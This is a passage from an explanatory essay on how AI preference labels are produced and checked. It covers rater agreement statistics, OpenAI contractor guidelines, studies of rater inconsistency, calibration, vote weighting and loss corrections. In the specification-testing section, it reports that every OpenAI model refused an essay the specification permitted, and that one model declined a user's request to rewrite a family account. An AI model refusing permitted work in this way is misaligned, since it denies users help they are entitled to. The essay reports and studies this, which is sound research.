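Three AI graders then read the whole specification and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. A majority of graders faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar, and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for risky information that could serve legitimate research, where helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

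The graders also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, the three pairs of graders agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of verdicts. Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1% of the answers, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Graders finding fault at random at those rates would agree on slightly more than half of the verdicts.

After reading the graders' disagreements, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One grader passed it because everything in it was true, and another failed it because leaving out established science was inaccurate. The specification needed a definition that settles whether omission counts as inaccuracy. In a second case, a model explained how banks assess loans, and the graders differed over whether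 an educational example needs a warning that it isn't financial advice. A borderline example would settle that. In a third, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One grader cited the rule that lets a model push back for the user's own good, and another cited the rule that lets users transform their own material. Both rules were clear enough, but nothing established which takes priority.

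The wording of the criteria probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues say no grader was consistently strict or lenient, but Claude 4 Sonnet faulted about a third more answers than the other two graders. Some of the gap may come from how serious a flaw has to be before a grader objects, and more precise definitions won't necessarily change that.

Some rules were unclear even where all the models agreed. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement among the models would have missed this case. In another case, every model declined to explain how to build a gun from household items, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others just refused. The graders passed them all. That verdict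 was right as a test of compliance, but it would have been useless as a preference label because refusals that suggested safer options ranked no higher than those that didn't.

The requests were designed to create conflicts and the graders were AI models, so these percentages do not describe ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues argue that people would also find the same passages open to interpretation, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not rewrite the unclear rules and grade the answers again, so the study shows where criteria fail but not how much revising them would help.

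### Criteria in use at OpenAI

Some of the best recent evidence on working criteria comes from leaked internal OpenAI documents about hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. Cox (2026) reported on the documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the technology site 404 Media. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and rates and critiques several answers. According to Clubic, a French technology site that summarised the report, each prompt has four answers. The contractor notes at least three points on which the answers match or miss the intended behaviour, scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and gives written reasons.

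The rater's summary of the request is useful because a preference label does not record what the rater thought the user wanted. If two Project Lily contractors score an answer 2 and 6, their summaries can show whether they judged its quality differently or understood the request differently.

The criteria vary in precision. One guide, which Cox quotes, defines an excellent response partly by a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Like "polite" in the shop's first rule, "appropriately" is imprecise, because each contractor has to decide how much warmth is appropriate. The rule against posing as a human is much better because it includes an example of what is allowed and one of what isn't, which helps raters more than a paragraph about anthropomorphism would. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that ChatGPT may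 write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".

Tom's Hardware reports that contractors also flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. However, the guide that Cox quotes lists accurate help as part of an excellent response. If a score of 7 means "hard to improve" only in tone and helpfulness, a developer who treats it as a judgement of the whole answer will reward confident errors. OpenAI may check facts separately.

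A contractor also complained about the guidelines. According to Tom's Hardware, the contractor said they keep changing and often contradict themselves. Báo Gia Lai, a Vietnamese newspaper, gives a milder version, in which the guidelines are updated frequently and their requirements are sometimes hard to reconcile. Both accounts come from one person, so they can't show how common the problem is. Frequent revision could even be a good sign, since a team should change its rules when it finds cases that divide raters. The danger is mixing labels made before and after a change, and OpenAI has not made public how it handles this.

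### When agreement is a loss

A drawback of detailed rules is that the labels record the rule-writer's taste rather than the raters' own, and agreement figures don't show this. The shop's raters now agree on B because the shop decided that directness matters more than ceremony. A different shop, perhaps one whose customers expect a gentle refusal, could write the opposite rule and get equally high agreement on A.

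Some researchers object in principle to making raters apply criteria in the same way. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Leonardelli and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that disagreement is part of judging offensive language and that projects should not force raters to agree. A rater may recognise an insult that the rule-writer has never heard. If a rule overrides her judgment, the labels become more consistent but less accurate.

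Vague criteria don't protect minority tastes either, though. Dsouza and Kovatchev also cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooling everyone's preferences in RLHF can favour the majority and ignore the rest. The effect can be strong. Take the rhymed goldfish poem, with the lead of 0.85 that a 70% majority gives it. If training finds the best balance between the score and the penalty for drift, the odds of writing that poem rather than the other rise by a factor of

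$$e^{0.85/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is almost 5,000. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but a seven-to-three preference among raters can still lead the model to choose the preferred option almost every time. A rule that rhyme always wins would change the model's behavior only a little more. It would do more damage to the data by removing the labels of the other 30%, which are needed to serve those people separately. Poddar and colleagues, also cited by Dsouza and Kovatchev, trained reward models that distinguish users with different preferences, and these did 10 to 25% better than existing methods. That approach needs labels that record the differences.

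Criteria should remove differences between raters when the developer is responsible for the answer and there is a fact or policy to apply. For example, a shop may choose its own tone, OpenAI may decide that ChatGPT must not claim to be a chef, and a rater's taste should not decide whether a medical answer is correct. But removing differences is a loss when readers are the proper judges and disagree, as they do over poems, humour or how much detail to give. Many projects contain both kinds of question, which a developer can separate by asking raters which answer follows the rules and then which they would rather have received. If four in ten of the shop's raters say that answer B follows the rules but that they would rather have received answer A, the shop can keep its rule, knowing that many customers may dislike the result.

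## Measuring whether raters agree with each other and with themselves

Once the shop has settled its rule on courtesy and directness, it can check whether raters apply it the same way by giving two of them the same pairs of answers. If they choose the same answer in 73 of 100 pairs, their agreement rate is 73%. Two raters who flipped coins would agree on about 50 pairs, so the rate needs to be corrected for chance.

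### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa makes that correction for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance if each rater assigned labels without reading the answers but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each choose the first-shown answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first answer on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, so $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance, is 50%. If they agree on 73% of pairs, kappa is 0.46. If each rater instead chooses the first answer 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of pairs (64% both first, 4% both second), and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. A shared habit of picking the first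 answer could then account for nearly all of their agreement.

If raters tend to pick the first answer, shuffling the order separately for each rater can keep that habit from inflating agreement. Two raters who pick the first answer 80% of the time without reading will match on 68% of pairs if they see the same order, but on only 50% if the order is shuffled separately for each.

Kappa also falls when one label is rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that this happens in safety work, where nearly every label may be "no", and therefore reports raw agreement as well. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of the shop's answers as insulting and agree on 92% of all answers. Kappa is again only 0.16, and here the low figure is informative because the raters rarely flag the same answers. Out of 100 answers, they both flagged one, each flagged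 four that the other passed, and they both passed the remaining 91.

Kappa suits two raters who label the same items with unordered labels such as A and B. In a project with forty raters, each pair usually goes to whoever is free, and some projects ask for scores instead of choices. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, copes with missing labels, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It starts from disagreement:

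$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures, treats a negative alpha as a sign of systematic disagreement.

Alpha and Cohen's kappa are roughly equivalent for two raters with unordered labels and no missing labels, but only when both raters use the labels in similar proportions. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among these statistics, calls them equivalent without that last condition. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while alpha pools all the raters' labels. If one rater picks the first answer 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, they can agree on at most 40% of pairs. At that maximum, kappa is about 0.12 but alpha is about −0.2, because alpha counts the raters' opposite tendencies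 as disagreement. Alpha is therefore the safer choice when raters are meant to be interchangeable.

### From agreement to error

What matters for training is how many labels are wrong, and neither statistic gives that number directly. The agreement rate gives an estimate under the assumptions made earlier for a crowd worker and an expert, namely one right answer per pair and independent mistakes at the same rate $e$:

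$$p_o = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% implies that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. If the raters also use the two labels equally often, kappa equals $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is each rater's error rate. A developer can use kappa to estimate the effect of random error, which multiplies the number of labels a project needs by about $1/\kappa$.

| Agreement rate | Kappa, labels evenly split | Implied error rate | Labels needed, relative to no error |
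|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | no number is enough |
| 63% | 0.26 | 25% | 3.8 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 1.25 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. But nothing in the table changes abruptly at 0.6. A project with a kappa of 0.46 needs about 30% more labels than one at 0.6, which adds to its costs, but its feedback is still useful.

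Assuming equal error rates does little harm. Two raters would also agree on 73% of pairs if one were perfect and the other were wrong 27% of the time, and adding a third rater can distinguish these cases. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 73% of pairs and with Carl on 73%, but Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 63%. The same algebra then gives Ana an error rate of about 5% and the other two about 25% each.

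The assumption that raters make mistakes independently matters more. Suppose half the pairs are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half are so hard that raters guess. Two raters will agree on 75% of pairs. The formula turns this into an error rate of 15%, but 25% of the labels are wrong. The estimate is too low because the raters' mistakes fall on the same pairs.

A shared bias has the same effect. The hurried raters in the earlier example, who favoured longer answers, were wrong on 25% of pairs. Two of them would agree on 76% of pairs, which implies an error rate of only 14%. If they always chose the longer answer, they would agree on every pair and still be wrong on 25% of them, so it is best to treat the implied error rate as a rough minimum.

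The calculation is meaningful only when there is a right answer. If 84% of raters prefer the rhymed goldfish poem and 16% sincerely prefer the looser one, two raters picked at random will agree 73% of the time. The formula would then give an error rate of 16%, even though no rater had made a mistake.

### Asking the same rater twice

Giving a rater the same item twice without telling her helps separate differences of opinion from inconsistency. If her mistakes are random and independent each time, she will agree with herself about as often as with an equally accurate colleague. If she agrees with herself much more often than with her colleagues, she differs from them in some stable way, such as her taste or how she reads the criteria.

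The second time a rater sees a pair of answers, they should be in the opposite order, and enough time should have passed that she has forgotten her first choice. A rater who always picks the first answer would agree with herself every time if the order stayed the same, but never if it were reversed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters agree with themselves on pairwise choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better".

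If every change was a reversal, self-agreement of 68% corresponds to random error of 20%. Some changes may have been to "about the same", which would be less serious. The result is striking because these people were judging answers to their own questions, which nobody else could claim to judge better. With only 75 comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance, but the study still left slight preferences out when testing its models. Even self-agreement of 59% corresponds to about 29% error by the same calculation, so those labels were weak but probably still carried some information.

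A single rater's self-agreement is harder to estimate. With 20 repeats and a true rate of 75%, the measured rate will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to spot someone who clicks at random but too few to rank ordinary raters.

### Unstable scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues ask whether the ratings used in RLHF express preferences at all. They start from Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later survey researchers attributed this to people with no opinion answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

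Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' answers in conversations. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Neither dataset was designed to test whether people rate repeated items consistently, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

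| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These shares are poor estimates of how inconsistent raters are. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers to nearly the same prompt, and one answer may have been better. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a check in the paper's appendix, which applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs, 55% are inconsistent, perhaps because many of those pairs also compare different answers.

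The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests were equivalent in meaning in three pairs and that one was more harmful in the other four. For example, asking which personal details a school records about its pupils is more invasive than asking how it records grades. The percentages in the appendix imply that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, the rater gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score, as a careful rater should.

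The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Their paired scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Large differences occurred in 24% of paired scores on the reactor pair, compared with 5% on harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of paired scores put the less harmful request higher by more than 15 points. Wording evidently affects some harm ratings, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often.

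Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave inconsistent scores to identical answers from the same model to an identical prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and they sorted the cases by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
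| Constructed preference: the rater formed a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misread the answer or task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so they can't show how often people score the same answer differently. In sorting the cases, the researchers also relied on their own view of what a person could plausibly have a preference about. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they reasoned that nobody has real preferences about small talk.

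Another possible explanation for the greeting's unstable scores is that the rater didn't know what score an adequate greeting deserves. It could get 100 because nothing is wrong with it or 50 because nothing is special about it. The rater might still prefer it to a rude reply every time, so unstable scores don't necessarily mean unstable pairwise preferences.

### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

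Ghafouri and colleagues' most important claim is that inconsistency is directional. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in an equally large random sample of all that person's ratings, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than people above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistent raters are also more permissive, their errors go in the same direction, and the reward model will learn to be more permissive too. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a project couldn't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

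However, this measure doesn't use repeated items, and PluriHarms is a bad dataset for it because its requests deliberately vary in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues generated eleven versions of each starting prompt, from benign to unambiguously harmful, and selected mainly from the middle of the range. A rater who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one will give widely varying ratings within that theme and count as inconsistent, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will count as consistent and also give higher harm ratings. The correlation could therefore arise because some raters react to a request's topic instead of judging the request itself.

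Ghafouri and colleagues' headline result is that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the simulation in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure may combine the two counts, which add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%.

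Removing any half of the raters would change some verdicts, because many of the requests are borderline, and Ghafouri and colleagues give no figure for removing a random half. They also have no reference judgement to show which verdicts were right. They trained no model on the filtered ratings and say it remains open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model. Their strongest evidence is that some people score identical text very differently, but this doesn't establish how large the problem is in pairwise labels or how it affects a trained model.

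### When steady raters measure different things

Repeat tests also don't detect differences in how raters interpret a criterion, because each rater can pass by applying their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If a customer of the shop writes that a birthday present hasn't arrived, the first rater picks the answer with the most detail about the delay, the second picks the most sympathetic answer, and the third picks the one that explains how to get a refund.

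Comparing the raters would show that they differ, but not whether they disagree about what the customer needs or only about what the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and using differential item functioning, a statistical test from psychology for finding items that work differently for different groups of people.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Its raters scored how similar two answers were, and their judgements were highly stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay in reversed order. The correlation between raters was 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning, so people can evidently judge meaning consistently without sharing a standard for it.

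Raters who agree with themselves and with each other can still share an error. In a Hindustan Times opinion piece, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam imagines a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a benefit but omits the application deadline. If the criteria cover only the accuracy of the stated facts, five careful reviewers will all pass the answer, and pass it again next month, although a citizen who relies on it will miss the deadline.

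*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) warns that AI raters can be more consistent than people without being more accurate. In that study, a language model that scored sections of research papers reproduced its own scores more closely than human raters reproduced theirs.

### How often researchers report agreement

Many published studies omit agreement figures, and without them an outsider can't estimate the random error in a set of labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated longer texts written by models. Only 46% of the papers reported how far raters agreed, rising to 51% among those that stated they had more than one rater. About 30% explained how they had resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. The reviewers counted any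 mention, however brief.

Earlier surveys found lower rates. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers reported an analysis of agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found agreement figures in 12 of 44 papers on summarising long documents. Reporting may have improved, but the surveys covered different kinds of work. All the surveys cover research papers that use people to evaluate texts, so they don't show how often companies measure agreement on the labels they train on. Some papers may also have measured agreement without reporting it.

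An agreement percentage alone is often too imprecise to be useful. Mei and colleagues found that papers reporting agreement measured it on a median of 190 items, and that only 17% of all the papers gave the number of items. With 190 items, a measured agreement of 73% is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 79%. That range implies an error rate of 12% to 21%, which means that 1.7 to 3 times as many labels are needed as would be if the labels had no errors. Fewer than one paper in ten reported a margin of error or similar statistic for its human ratings.

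Mei and colleagues' own paper shows how easily such figures can be misreported. Its description of its methods gives the reviewers' agreement on yes/no questions as 81%, with a kappa of 0.51, but a sample passage meant as a template for other researchers gives it as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54.

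## Calibrating raters and adjusting for their differences

When two of the shop's raters pick different answers to the same customer, there are at least five possible reasons. Each needs a different response, so the shop has to find out why the raters disagree before it can do anything useful.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater contradicts herself on repeated items, even clear ones | Exclude her labels or give them less weight |
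| Missing knowledge | She is consistent, but wrong on one kind of question | Teach her, or send those questions to someone who knows |
| An unclear rule | Each rater is consistent, and their written reasons rest on different readings | Rewrite the rule |
| Near-equal answers | Raters call their preference slight and often reverse it | Record a tie |
| Different values | Raters read the rule the same way and still disagree, consistently | Decide whose preference counts, or keep both |

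*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless rater as someone who attends to some items and labels the rest at random. If she attends to 80% of items and labels those correctly, her error rate is 10%, because half of her random labels are wrong. Collecting more votes would reduce the effect of these random errors, but not of errors caused by misreading a rule. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to diagnose the problem before choosing a remedy. They would exclude answers from people who have no preference, repair questions that people misunderstand, and apply methods for representing diverse values only to preferences that prove stable.

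### Why raters disagree in real preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one that tested OpenAI's specification, gives some evidence of how common these causes are. The team obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets whose earlier releases contained only pooled labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. Raters favored opposite answers, at least one of them more than slightly, on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

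The researchers then read samples of these divided pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals of different kinds | 20% | 0% |
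| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than errors. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

Their method supports a weaker conclusion. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and a visible difference in length may not be why the raters disagreed. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. No rater judged a pair twice, so there is no way to tell a passing whim from a lasting preference. They also left out pairs on which every preference was slight, where random choices are most likely. Still, length, formatting and refusals account for a large part of the table, and a developer can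 write a rule for each. Calibration could therefore remove many of these disagreements, though removing them may not be desirable.

Ordinary reward models mostly fail to reflect disagreement between raters. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on pooled scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 apart when most raters called it a tie, and 1.34 apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A model trained on many labels for an evenly split pair would score both answers equally, but in practice it gets only a few labels for the pair and generalises from others.

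The researchers also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. When given one pair of answers that strongly divided raters and one that raters agreed on, the best of these models identified the divisive pair 65% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary reward models did so 40% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On HelpSteer2, two of the three distributional designs predicted raters' choices about as well as the ordinary models did, so modelling disagreement need not reduce accuracy.

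*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with rater disagreement to test reward models that predict both an average and a spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and models the remaining disagreement. It treats disagreement over whether the losing answer is "normal" or "bad" as legitimate only if the raters agree which answer lost. The shop's two raters chose opposite answers, so their disagreement would not count as legitimate.

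Leaving opposite preferences mixed together can also lead a reward model to pick up irrelevant cues, such as text format. This tended to happen in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built large preference datasets. Stating the criterion behind each preference helped the developers avoid it.

### Practice, discussion and adjudication

Calibrating human raters usually starts with a test. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring, raters read the guidelines and studied three worked examples for each type of risk: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They then labelled a pilot set alone and discussed their disagreements as a group. Only those who had matched at least 80% of the reference labels in the pilot went on to the main task.

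Such a test is imprecise when it has few items. The *SafeTutors* pilot had 30 items in two stages and 15 in the third. With 30 items, a rater who is right 70% of the time passes about one time in six, and a rater who is right 85% of the time fails about as often. With 15 items, the weaker rater passes about 30% of the time. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of writing feedback, used a quiz on only three stories. A short quiz can identify raters who haven't read the instructions, but it can't rank the others.

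Practice rounds are instead meant to reveal misunderstandings. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of AI advice, two raters independently score the same ten answers on scales from 0 to 3, then discuss every difference of two points or more. The round is ungraded, so raters have little to lose by scoring as they really would. *TofuEval* (2024), a study of errors in summaries, repeated its pilot several times until agreement levelled off, giving each rater individual feedback and revising the guidelines after each round. A weakness of this stopping rule is that agreement also levels off when all the raters have learned the same mistake.

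When a rater lacks the knowledge to judge a prompt, a different rater is sometimes needed. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose preference data came from raters who all went through a compulsory calibration phase. Controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts went only to staff with extra training in ethics and safety.

Disagreements that survive discussion can go to a senior rater. Suppose two ordinary raters each make independent errors on 25% of pairs, and the senior rater errs on 10%. The ordinary raters disagree on 37.5% of pairs, and the senior rater gets a tenth of those wrong, or 3.75% of the total. The ordinary raters agree on the wrong answer in another 6.25%. The final error rate is 10%, the same as if the senior rater had judged every pair, but she spends little more than a third of the time. However, she doesn't see the pairs on which the ordinary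 raters agree, and they will agree on the wrong answer more often if they share a bias. Sending her a sample of the agreed pairs would reveal such errors.

### Does training make raters more accurate?

Most projects that calibrate their raters have no comparison group, so they can't show what the calibration achieved. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) has one of the better designs. Seven raters coded a set of conversations before and after a workshop, and the researchers compared both rounds with the judgement of three experts. This measures accuracy as well as agreement, but every rater attended the workshop, so any gain could have come from practice.

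Controlled experiments exist mainly in fields that have rated people for decades, such as job appraisal. The usual method there is frame-of-reference training, in which raters score sample performances and discuss what each level of quality looks like. *Rater training revisited*, a meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), found that this training improves accuracy. *Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested its components separately against a demanding control group. Repeated practice ratings raised accuracy, and feedback on them raised it further. The instructional content made raters agree more with each other but no more accurate than the control group. Judging the training by agreement alone would therefore have credited the instruction rather than the practice and feedback.

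Results from medicine are less encouraging. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing. Training had no significant effect, although a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects. Some studies reported slightly better accuracy or reliability, some reported almost no change, and some found only that examiners became stricter. In a 1980 trial in the review, even the group that had a half-hour session and two more hours of discussion was no more consistent two months later.

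Thampy and colleagues saw the clearest benefits for borderline performances. If the same holds for preference labels, raters would benefit most from practicing on close pairs. Greater strictness would matter less, because a rater who lowers both scores by the same amount still prefers the same answer.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) gives the weakest support for quick training. In its experiment, people judged whether a passage came from a person or from GPT-3. Without training, they were right 49.9% of the time. Another 1,170 people first received one of three kinds of training: detailed instructions, three practice passages with explained answers, or three pairs to compare. Accuracy reached 55% at most. Only the practice passages made a significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant for any single type of text. The result shows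 that a few minutes of training can leave raters close to chance. At 55% accuracy, a project would need about 100 times as many labels as with perfect raters. However, guessing who wrote a passage is a different task from judging its quality, and GPT-3 is an old model.

The evidence is therefore strongest for practice with feedback and weaker for discussion alone. None of these experiments trained a language model on the resulting ratings, so they don't show that feedback from uncalibrated raters fails to improve the model.

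### Voting and weighting

A developer can also leave the raters as they are and adjust their labels, most simply by taking a majority vote. If three raters each make independent errors on 25% of pairs, the majority is wrong on 15.6% of them. With five raters, the figure falls to 10.4%. A majority vote doesn't correct an error that all the raters make, such as misreading the same rule.

Voting can strengthen a bias. The hurried raters who favoured longer answers were wrong on 70% of the pairs in which the shorter answer was better. If three of them judge independently, their majority vote is wrong on 78% of those pairs. The overall error rate still falls, from 25% to 22%, because voting removes most of the mistakes on the other pairs.

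Voting is also not always an efficient use of labels for training data. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, a project that labels each pair once needs four times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels. Three votes per pair reduce that to 2.1 times as many pairs, but require 6.3 times as many labels. A team with plenty of unlabelled pairs does better to label new ones once and let the reward model average out the mistakes. Several votes per pair are more useful in a test set, where each answer serves as a reference, and for finding out which raters to trust.

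In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' reliability without any reference answers. It can start from the majority vote and work in a loop:

1. Treat the majority's choice on each pair as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate from how often she departs from the provisional answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and record how probable each answer is.
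4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

When the two answers are equally likely to be better in advance, the weight of a rater with error rate $e$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

A rater with 10% error has a weight of 2.20, and one with 30% error has a weight of 0.85. The first rater outweighs two raters with 30% error, but three would outvote her. At 50% error the weight is zero. Above 50% it is negative, because the votes of a rater who is usually wrong are informative when reversed.

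The loop changes the result for Ana, Ben and Carl, the three raters whose agreement rates implied errors of about 5%, 25% and 25%. Ana disagrees with the majority on about 9% of pairs, and Ben and Carl on 19% each. With weights based on these first estimates of their errors, Ben and Carl together still outvote Ana. But she agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, and after a few rounds the estimates shift enough for her vote to outweigh theirs combined. With enough pairs, the estimates settle near the true error rates, and the final labels are wrong on 5% of pairs, compared with 8% under a majority vote.

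The full method estimates a table for each rater instead of a single rate, so it can represent a rater who calls too many pairs ties. It assumes that each pair has one right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters favour long answers, the method will treat the long answer as correct and estimate high error rates for a careful rater who keeps choosing the short one.

### Correcting the training for wrong labels

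If each pair has only one label, there are no votes to weigh, but a developer can change the loss function. Label smoothing treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. With an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$, it mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its reverse:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{reverse})$$

Label smoothing prevents extreme scores but doesn't undo the damage from wrong labels. Suppose every careful rater would prefer answer A, but 25% of labels are reversed. Ordinary training gives A a score lead of 1.10, and smoothing at 25% reduces that lead to 0.51.

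A method called robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reverse instead:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reverse})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the true error rate, the contributions of the wrong labels cancel out on average, leaving the loss that error-free labels would have given. But the developer has to know the rate.

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that needs only an upper limit. If $\Delta$ is the lead of the answer that the label favours, and $\eta$ is the assumed error rate, their loss is

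$$-\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

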